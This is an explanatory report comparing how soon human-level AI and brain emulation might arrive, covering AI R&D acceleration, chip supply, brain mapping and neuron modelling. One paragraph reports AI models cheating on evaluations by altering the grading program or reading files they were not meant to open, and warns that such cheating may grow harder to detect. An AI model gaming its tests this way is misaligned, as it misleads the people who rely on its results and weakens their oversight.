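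The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

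METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work, which helps its credibility, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning and have to take the 80% largely on trust.

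Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If compute keeps growing as before, better methods must contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

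The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker than it looks, since one number comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own work. Lewis (2026) also argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so "twice as fast" on this index could be a different multiple on another. Still, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clearest when the data include models that Anthropic has not released, so people who judge from public models may well have an outdated picture.

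Human-level AI would arrive before brain emulation even if machine learning only continued to progress at its earlier rate. Any acceleration would widen that lead, unless AI sped up brain research even more.

### Would today's weaknesses have to last for decades?

Current models have serious faults, and any of them could delay human-level AI. But most people who estimate when brain emulation will arrive put it decades away, so a fault would have to last about that long for emulation to come first.

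A model that succeeds half the time can't replace a competent employee. METR's tests suggest that the failures are partly concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, and Metavert observes that the ratio between the two is not closing. But both horizons are growing at about the same rate, so demanding more reliability mostly means waiting longer. If a job needed so much reliability that the usable horizon were a hundred times shorter, models would need between six and seven doublings to catch up, which would take about two years and four months at 129 days per doubling. METR can't yet measure 99% reliability,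 though it expects a similar trend there. Unreliability would let brain emulation come first only if this trend broke and did not recover for decades.

Training favors whatever scores well, and sometimes the easiest way for a model to score well is to cheat. It might alter the program that grades it, or find the answer in a file it was not supposed to open. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. Removing that share would lower a success rate of 50% to 42%, too small a change to explain a sevenfold rise every year. The more worrying possibility is that cheating becomes harder to detect as the work becomes harder to check, so that models get better at appearing competent without becoming more competent. This is a more immediate problem for safety than for timing. For it to let brain emulation come before human-level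 AI, it would have to persist across most kinds of mental work for decades, despite the efforts of companies whose customers notice when the work is wrong.

**Language models learn little after training.** This weakness bears most directly on whether a machine counts as human-level, because people learn on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can work from the text it is given, including its own earlier notes, but it doesn't build up skill as someone does over ten years at the same firm. METR's comparison with newcomers partly hides this weakness, because newcomers lack that experience too.

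Developers can retrain a model on new material, but they haven't solved how to let it keep learning from a few experiences without damaging what it has already learned. If this remained unsolved for several decades, AI could be highly capable but still lack this human ability, and emulation would have time to catch up. But researchers can test a new learning method on a small model now and on a large one a month later. Emulation faces a harder version of the same problem, because scientists would first have to find out how living synapses change.

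**Slower growth in chip supply.** Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The total power of installed chips has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 by Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but its growth will slow towards that of sales if sales keep growing at their present rate. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

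Computing power that grows 2.5 times a year increases tenfold in two and a half years. If growth fell to 20% a year, the same increase would take almost 13 years, which would delay anyone relying on larger training runs alone. Developers also get more from each chip. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

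A chip shortage would let brain emulation catch up with machine learning only if it were severe and lasted for decades. Even then, the shortage would slow both, because running a human emulation would take thousands of the same chips.

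## Why is mapping a human brain so slow?

Machine-learning experiments are digital, but brain mappers have to work with physical tissue. Their process starts with preserving a dead brain and ends with correcting errors in the software's tracing of its neurons. It has produced complete maps of worm and fly nervous systems, but a human brain has almost 15 million times the volume of the largest nervous system mapped so far, and the time most steps take grows in proportion to volume.

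### Fixing, slicing and imaging

Mapping starts as the animal dies, when technicians pump chemicals through its blood vessels to hold the brain's structure in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which binds to cell membranes and makes them visible under an electron microscope. Electron microscopes show much finer detail than light microscopes. In the usual method, a machine then cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, so one cubic millimetre of brain yields about 33,000 of the thinnest sections.

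The sections have to be thin because the brain's wiring is so fine. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the narrowest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains a million billion voxels.

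Coarser images would be much faster to make, because doubling a voxel's width divides the number of voxels by eight. SYNAPSE, a group of laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a human brain would take a little over two years. But many synapses are only 200 or 300 nanometres wide, so these images would show cells and long-distance cables without showing which neurons connect. Imaging the same brain at 10 nanometres would take 27,000 times as many voxels.

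The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They peak at 3.6 billion voxels a second, but average only 100 to 200 million over months of operation because of stoppages and sample changes.

### Shape without chemistry

Electron microscope images show where the membranes are, and therefore the shape of each neuron and the position of its synapses. They show very little about which proteins are present, because different receptors (the proteins that detect a neighbour's signals) look alike under a heavy-metal stain. A modeller needs this information because the proteins affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires.

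Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show enough detail. Without expansion, light can't separate two points much closer than 250 nanometres. Technicians soak a slice of brain in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and link the tissue's molecules to it. They then soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the molecules apart. By repeating this with more gels, one laboratory has expanded mouse brain tissue about 24-fold in each direction. Expanding a human brain twentyfold in each direction would multiply its volume by 8,000, producing nearly ten cubic metres of gel.

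Because the microscope uses light, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to the proteins they want to see. Current methods can show about 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue. LICONN, a technique published in 2025, combined this labelling with enough detail to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy. It also distinguished synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it.

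The extra chemistry takes time because each round of antibodies has to soak in and wash out, and the microscope then has to scan the tissue again. LICONN's developers have trained a model to predict where some proteins are from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the number of rounds. Expansion can also distort the tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the problems still unsolved at large scale.

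### Tracing and proofreading

After imaging, software lines up the images and traces the neurons through them. One widely used program, described in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), starts from a point inside a cell and keeps adding neighbouring points that belong to the same cell. It can mistakenly break one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or join parts of different neurons (a merge error).

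Even very rare errors can prevent software from tracing a long nerve fibre correctly. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software makes a random error once in every 50,000 images, the chance of tracing the whole fibre correctly is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. Some human nerve fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine, so at the same error rate their chance would be far lower.

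Proofreaders find and correct these errors by hand. According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The 2025 survey gives the same mouse figure, citing Thomas Macrina, but only for the nearby branches of one of the hardest types of cell. Macrina worked on the largest mouse map as a graduate student and then founded Zetta AI, which aligns, traces and proofreads brain images for other research groups (Princeton University, 2025).

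### What researchers have mapped so far

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Mapped by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system, in about ten worms |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord, in a male and a female |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | The whole brain, imaged and traced by software but not fully proofread |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 2% of its neurons proofread as of 2025 |
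| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain, with about 100 neurons proofread as of 2025 |

The map of the male fly is the largest by number of neurons, with 166,691, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025; final version in *Cell*, September 2026), Berg, Beckett and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years.

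The map is complete in that it includes essentially every neuron the team could trace, but it doesn't include every synapse. The software detected about 312 million synapses, and only 40.1% of them have a proofread neuron at both ends, which gives the roughly 125 million that Januszewski and Jain report for the finished map. For most of the rest, the receiving end is a loose fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. About 18% of the synapses the software reported were not real, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Two neurons often share many synapses, so the map may still contain most of the strong connections between neurons. Berg and colleagues also used software to predict which chemical each neuron releases, so electron microscopy can provide some chemical information indirectly.

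The zebrafish brain is the next whole brain due to be mapped, and the first from an animal with a backbone. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded activity in about 70,000 neurons of one young fish, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons reported that the team expected the full map in 2026. The team has released a preliminary version, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the proofread version as "upcoming".

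Researchers are still mapping a small part of the mouse brain. Google Research is helping to map 2–3% of it, in a region important for memory. The project is one of 11 in a $150 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The programme aims to finish scanning that part by 2028, and to have the infrastructure by 2033 to map the whole mouse brain.

The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It is a slab about 0.17 millimetres thick, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

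### Scaling up to a human brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels 10 nanometres wide. An electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would take about 80 years to image it, and 20 microscopes could finish in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so one microscope would take about 190,000 years.

LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, a rate of about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, but it used an inexpensive standard microscope. A microscope that lights up a whole sheet of tissue at once records about 56 times as many voxels a second, but so far its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. The last row of the table shows what would happen if engineers combined that speed with LICONN's detail, which nobody has done yet.

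| Method | Cubic millimetres a year per microscope | Microscope-years for a mouse brain | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6 | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion, current optics | 1.3 | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion, faster optics | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

Mapping a human brain in five years would require 38,000 electron microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion. Only a handful of facilities in the world now have more than one of the fast ones. The faster expansion method would need 3,200 light microscopes, which would cost $0.8 billion at perhaps $250,000 each. This is by far the most promising route to a human map, but it depends on a combination of methods that has not yet been tested.

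All three estimates assume much faster imaging than the male fly project achieved. That project ran seven microscopes for 13 months, or 7.6 microscope-years, and at the same rate a mouse brain would take about 46,000 microscope-years. The fly team used a slower type of electron microscope, which shaves the surface off the tissue with an ion beam and images what is underneath. Its very fine depth resolution makes tracing easier, so faster imaging can create more work for proofreaders if it produces worse images.

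Proofreading looks even less feasible at current speeds. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the human sample. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. The true number could be higher, because the sample was so thin that it cut off most long fibres, and a complete neuron would take longer to check. It could also be lower, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple. But the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for people to be able to do the work by hand.

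Schons puts the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 for recent maps of small animals. For mice and rats, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to about $0.01 per neuron.

The price has fallen by a factor of 165 in roughly forty years, and would have to fall by another factor of 10,000 from its level for the small animals. At the same average pace, this would take about 70 years. This estimate is rough at best, because it compares different species and the price has not fallen steadily. Recent progress in proofreading is the main reason to expect a faster decline.

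### How much faster could it get?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks the estimate down:

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning and tracing | 2 years | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

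The steps could overlap, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, though the table's figures work out to between 86% and 95%. In either case, a mouse map would become several times cheaper if software could do the proofreading.

Schons now thinks a map of a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million. That estimate relies on expansion microscopy and two newer ways of reducing the proofreading.

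**PATHFINDER** is an AI system from Google and Janelia, presented by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*. It breaks the images into short pieces of neuron, proposes ways to join them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. It learned what neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. In a test on mouse cortex, it let proofreaders cover tissue up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it has yet to be shown to work on other datasets and types of microscope.

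Even after an 84-fold improvement, a mouse brain would take roughly 3,700 person-years of work. Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, which works out to 7.4 million hours for a mouse brain. A later result from Google supports this figure. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the total must be about 3,600 person-years.

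At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, this would cost about $74 million, down from $7 billion and affordable for a mouse brain. A human brain at the same rate would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. Dividing the earlier figure of 300 billion hours by 84 gives only about 4 billion hours, but that is still nearly two million person-years, so proofreading a human brain will require software that needs almost no human help.

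Software hasn't reached that point even for flies. *Probe-EM* (2026), which introduces another tool for tracing neurons, says that proofreading a single fly brain takes tens of person-years. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) took more than 50 person-years to map about 25,000 neurons in half of a female fly's central brain. The later male fly map needed about an eighth as much labour per neuron.

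**Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before anyone traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. After expanding the tissue, researchers stain for the markers one after another, and each neuron appears in its own combination of colours. Eighteen markers, each present or absent, allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. If a section is missing or damaged, software can still match the pieces of a neuron on either side by their barcode, whereas ordinary tracing would lose the fibre.

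The barcodes don't have to be unique across the brain, because location also helps identify a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, only about 10 million of 80 billion human neurons would share both a barcode and a synapse with another neuron.

Getting the genes for the markers into the neurons is a harder problem. Viruses usually carry them, and the survey describes as a breakthrough a virus that can reach 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. Mapping a brain requires reaching nearly all of them. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so they must receive the genes while the brain is alive. Laboratories can do that with mice, but a human would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and nobody could barcode a brain donated without that treatment.

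In December 2024, Payne predicted that E11 Bio could help produce a map of a whole mouse brain within five years, at a hundredth of the previous cost. The plan was to increase the variety of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year.

The $100 million estimate for a mouse is plausible but optimistic. PATHFINDER alone can't bring the cost that low, because imaging a mouse brain by electron microscopy would cost $200–300 million even if proofreading were free. Expansion microscopy would have to be much cheaper, as Payne expects, and work across a whole brain. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. Even that would be far below Wellcome's estimate from three years earlier.

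### What software can't speed up

Even if AI could align, trace and proofread the images perfectly, instantly and for free, Wellcome's mouse project would still spend five years on imaging. Schons's estimate for a human map already assumes that proofreading is basically automated, and it is about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. The first map would cost more than a dollar per neuron, about a hundred times the budget of a $1 billion project.

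Compression could make the amount of data manageable. At two bytes per voxel, a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Existing methods can shrink such images 128-fold without harming neuron tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, an amount that a few large data centres could hold.

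The chemical steps are harder to speed up, because preservatives have to spread through the tissue, gels have to set and swell, and antibodies have to soak in. One expansion method takes four to five days from preserving a thin slice of brain to imaging it. Laboratories can process many slices at once, so a human brain wouldn't take thousands of years, but even with unlimited equipment the preparation would take weeks. With realistic equipment it would take years, because a human brain contains about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue, and people or robots have to cut, soak, mount and scan all of it.

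More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but they cost money and factories have to build them. AI could help by designing better microscopes and running the robots. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

Physical experiments also limit how quickly the method can improve. A programmer who finds a mistake in the tracing software can fix it and run it again on the same images. But if a stain fails, or researchers learn after the scan that they should have labelled another protein, they may need another brain, because cutting and expanding the tissue destroys it. They would presumably practise on many mice, and perhaps monkeys, before trying a human. If the aim was to copy a particular person, they would have only one brain to work with.

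## Why is a wiring map not enough to run a brain?

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a computer model that behaves like a whole worm. Modellers lack data rather than computing power. Schons points out that one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and the worm has about 300. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but to run the network modellers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each cell responds, which chemicals alter those responses, and how all of this changes with experience.

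### What the map leaves out

Images show how many synapses join two neurons and how large they are, but they don't directly measure a synapse's strength, which is how much a spike in one neuron changes the voltage of the next. Modellers usually assume that more synapses make a stronger connection. Electron microscopy also can't identify most proteins, including the ion channels, which let charged atoms through the membrane and largely determine how easily a cell fires and how fast it recovers. Maps also tend to miss some gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

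Other signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and change how any cell with the right receptor behaves, for seconds or hours. The worm makes more than 300 kinds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in worms' heads and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring, because some passed outside the synapses. Worms depend unusually heavily on this kind of signalling, so the mismatch may be smaller in other animals. But a mouse brain contains 500 to 850 known peptides, and researchers can track only a few in a living animal.

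The map is also a snapshot of dead tissue. It may hold the results of everything the animal learned, but it doesn't show the update rules by which activity changes neurons and synapses over minutes to days.

### The simplest spiking neuron

Many large brain simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a single point with a voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting value between them. One common form is:

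τ · d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V*) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

*I*(*t*) = *w* · Σⱼ *s*ⱼ · *n*ⱼ · *a*ⱼ(*t*)

The first equation gives the rate at which the voltage *V* changes over time *t*. The second adds up the current *I* that arrives from every neuron *j* connected to this one. When *V* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and *V* drops to a reset value *V*ᵣ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where a modeller gets the value |
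|---|---|---|
| *n*ⱼ | Number of synapses from neuron *j* | The wiring map |
| *s*ⱼ | +1 if neuron *j* excites, −1 if it inhibits | Software can predict it from images of fly brains; otherwise from the cell's chemistry or type |
| *w* | Strength of one synapse | Measurements of a few cells, or a guess |
| *a*ⱼ(*t*) | Pulse that follows each spike of neuron *j* | The simulation gives the timing; the shape needs measurement |
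| τ | Time the voltage takes to leak away | Measurement or a guess |
| *R* | Resistance of the membrane, which sets how far a current moves the voltage | Measurement or a guess |
| *V*₀, θ, *V*ᵣ | Resting, threshold and reset voltages | Measurement or a guess |

Small errors in the last three rows can greatly change how often a neuron fires, even between neurons that could look identical on a wiring map. Suppose a neuron's threshold is 7 millivolts above its resting voltage, τ is 20 milliseconds, and a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by 10 millivolts. If the neuron resets to its resting voltage after firing, it reaches threshold about every 24 milliseconds (20 × ln(10/3)), or about 42 times a second. With a threshold of 9 millivolts, it would fire about 22 times a second. With the original threshold but a third less resistance, the same input could raise the voltage by only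 6.7 millivolts, so the neuron would never fire.

Multi-compartment models keep the neuron's shape by dividing it into short compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and letting current flow between neighbours. They reproduce events that a point neuron can't have, such as a spike confined to one dendrite (a branch that receives signals). The compartments often use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, published in 1952, which track how channels open and close as the voltage changes. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment can take more than a thousand.

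A detailed model makes better use of the map, because the images give the length and thickness of every branch. But it also needs more values that the map doesn't give. A neuron modeled as five compartments, each with 14 types of ion channel, could need 70 channel densities in addition to the strengths of its synapses. Specialists disagree about whether a handful of compartments is usually enough or faithful models will need hundreds.

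### The recording gap

To fill in these blanks, modellers need recordings of real neurons. The most precise method is to seal a fine glass tube against a cell and measure its voltage, but this works on only one or a few cells at a time. To record thousands, researchers usually engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows into the cell, as it does after a spike. The glow changes slowly, so rapid spikes blur together. Newer proteins respond to voltage instead and can reveal single spikes, but their signal is weaker.

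Nobody has recorded at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling apart single cells and single spikes. These are some of the largest recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe:

| Animal and method | Neurons recorded together | Share of all neurons | Readings per second | Shows single spikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | About 150 | Half | 1.7 | No, though few worm neurons spike |
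| Larval zebrafish, calcium | Over 70,000 | 70–80% | About 1 | No |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 25–33% | Over 200 | Yes, in one fish |
| Mouse, calcium | Up to 1 million | About 1.4% | 2 | No |
| Human, electrodes | About 100 | About a billionth | 1,000 or more | Yes |

The worm recordings lasted 16 minutes each. A worm is hard to film because its head swings nearly twice its width every second and its body bends into loops. Schons argues that the lack of a worm emulation is therefore weaker evidence against the whole field than critics suppose, since a small animal can be harder to record than a large one. In the fruit fly, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and scatter light, so microscopes can film the whole brain but can't yet pick out every cell.

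Light scatters in mammalian brain tissue, so microscopes can make out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. If each neuron needs 200 readings a second, a mouse brain would produce 14 billion readings a second, about 7,000 times as many as the million-neuron recording in the table. A human brain would produce 17.2 trillion. In people, researchers also can't use most of the genetic engineering that makes neurons glow, and they implant electrodes during brain surgery that the patient needs anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be feasible, a much stronger claim than they make about mapping its wiring.

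### Why recordings alone don't settle the values

Even a complete recording might not be enough, because different parameter values can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B both excite neuron C, and they always fire together during the recording. A raises C's voltage by 3 millivolts and B raises it by 1. A model with those numbers swapped would fit the recording perfectly, and so would one in which A adds all 4 millivolts and B adds none. The error would appear only when one fired without the other, perhaps in a situation the animal didn't encounter during the recording.

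Something similar happened with a model of mouse visual cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, simulated about 230,000 neurons and adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from live mice. A later study compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of cortex, and found that they didn't match. To fix this, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

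If many settings produce the right activity, modellers need to find only one of them, though a model that matches ten minutes of activity may still go wrong in the next ten. Real brains seem to tolerate a lot of variation. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both worms get by. But evolution and development have presumably kept those differences within limits that work, and a modeller can't assume the same of settings chosen to match a short stretch of activity.

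The remedy is to switch neurons on or off and measure what happens. The wiring map greatly reduces the number of pairs to test. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, so experimenters could concentrate on roughly two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which Randi's experiment suggests is not always true in worms. Experimenters also have genetic tools that target particular types of cell in the fly, but they have nothing comparable for a living human brain.

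### A worm that crawls towards food

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most complete worm models. It simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a virtual body, which sends sensory signals back to the neurons. The model worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. When the researchers removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the model worm moved forward less well.

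Zhao and colleagues checked their model neurons against direct voltage recordings for only five cells and assigned values to the others by grouping cells with similar functions. They used an optimizer to find synapse properties that reproduced the overall pattern of activity in real worms, without strictly requiring them to match the known neurotransmitters. Much of the model's detail is therefore inferred. The model has one main behaviour and can't learn.

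### A fly brain that responds to sugar

The best evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot comes from a much simpler model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly connectome into about 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same cell properties, taken from earlier work. They tuned only one value, the strength of each synapse, which was also the same everywhere, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube.

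Activating the sugar neurons in the model sent a signal to MN9 every time. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, the signal reached MN9 in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. It predicted that 11 would activate MN9. When the team used light to switch on each type in live flies, ten of those 11 made the fly extend its feeding tube, as did four of the 95 types that the model had ruled out. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That slightly overstates how well the model did, because only 14 types had any effect, so always answering "no" would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model found ten of those 14 with only one false alarm.

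Two of the model's errors came from things that a wiring map doesn't contain. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. One cell type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing, and the model missed Phantom's effect. Another cell type, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that a neuropeptide was involved. When they disabled a gene that processes neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells were switched off.

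### Giving the fly a body

Philip Shiu now heads engineering at Eon Systems, the startup behind the "uploaded" fly of March 2026, and holds equity in it. The company's more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as an assembly of published parts. The brain is Shiu's model, with a separate model of the fly's visual system attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software passes sensory signals to the brain and the activity of a few output neurons to the body.

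In the demonstration, the fly follows a taste trail, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Activity in the connectome triggers the grooming and feeding and steers the walk, but the leg movements come from controllers that were already trained to imitate walking flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body. Eon Systems uses a handful, and its team chose the links from these neurons to the body partly by hand. Visual signals affect behaviour so little that the company calls them somewhat "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and Eon warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough.

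Independent researchers were blunter. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing this by swapping in a randomly connected brain and checking whether the behaviour persists. Brunton's worm-driven fly is a version of that test, and a network of only 300 neurons was enough to produce the behaviour. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to say Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

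The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes hand-chosen links and ready-made controllers. Either way, the walking is poor evidence about the connectome. The feeding and grooming responses have better support, but Shiu's team had already shown them in 2024 without a body.

### Eighty-six billion guesses

In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on about 14,000 GPUs. At the highest firing rate they tried, the simulation took about two minutes to run one second of brain activity. This showed that a computer can hold and update a network of that size.

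The model's wiring was mostly guesswork, based, according to Schons, on MRI scans of one of the researchers' brains. Zanichelli and colleagues say the scans resolved neuron density in blocks three millimetres wide, and an average block contains almost two million neurons. The scans could suggest how strongly one block connects to another, but not which neurons inside them connect. The model had about 48 trillion synapses, or fewer than 600 per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

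The team tuned the model to match brain scans that track blood flow, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But these scans average the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a vast number of different networks could produce the same averages. The simulation is useful for planning hardware, but it is based on almost no information about how that researcher thinks.

### From milliseconds to weeks

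All these models deal mainly with what a brain does over the next few seconds. A brain also changes as it works, and the slower the change, the less anyone knows about how to model it.

| Timescale | What changes | What modellers have |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well-tested equations, with values missing for most cells |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use | Simple models that fit laboratory data well |
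| Seconds to hours | Neuropeptides and other chemicals alter how cells respond | Little data, and most models leave them out |
| Minutes to days | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Several rules, tested mostly under artificial stimulation |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | No validated rules for a whole brain |

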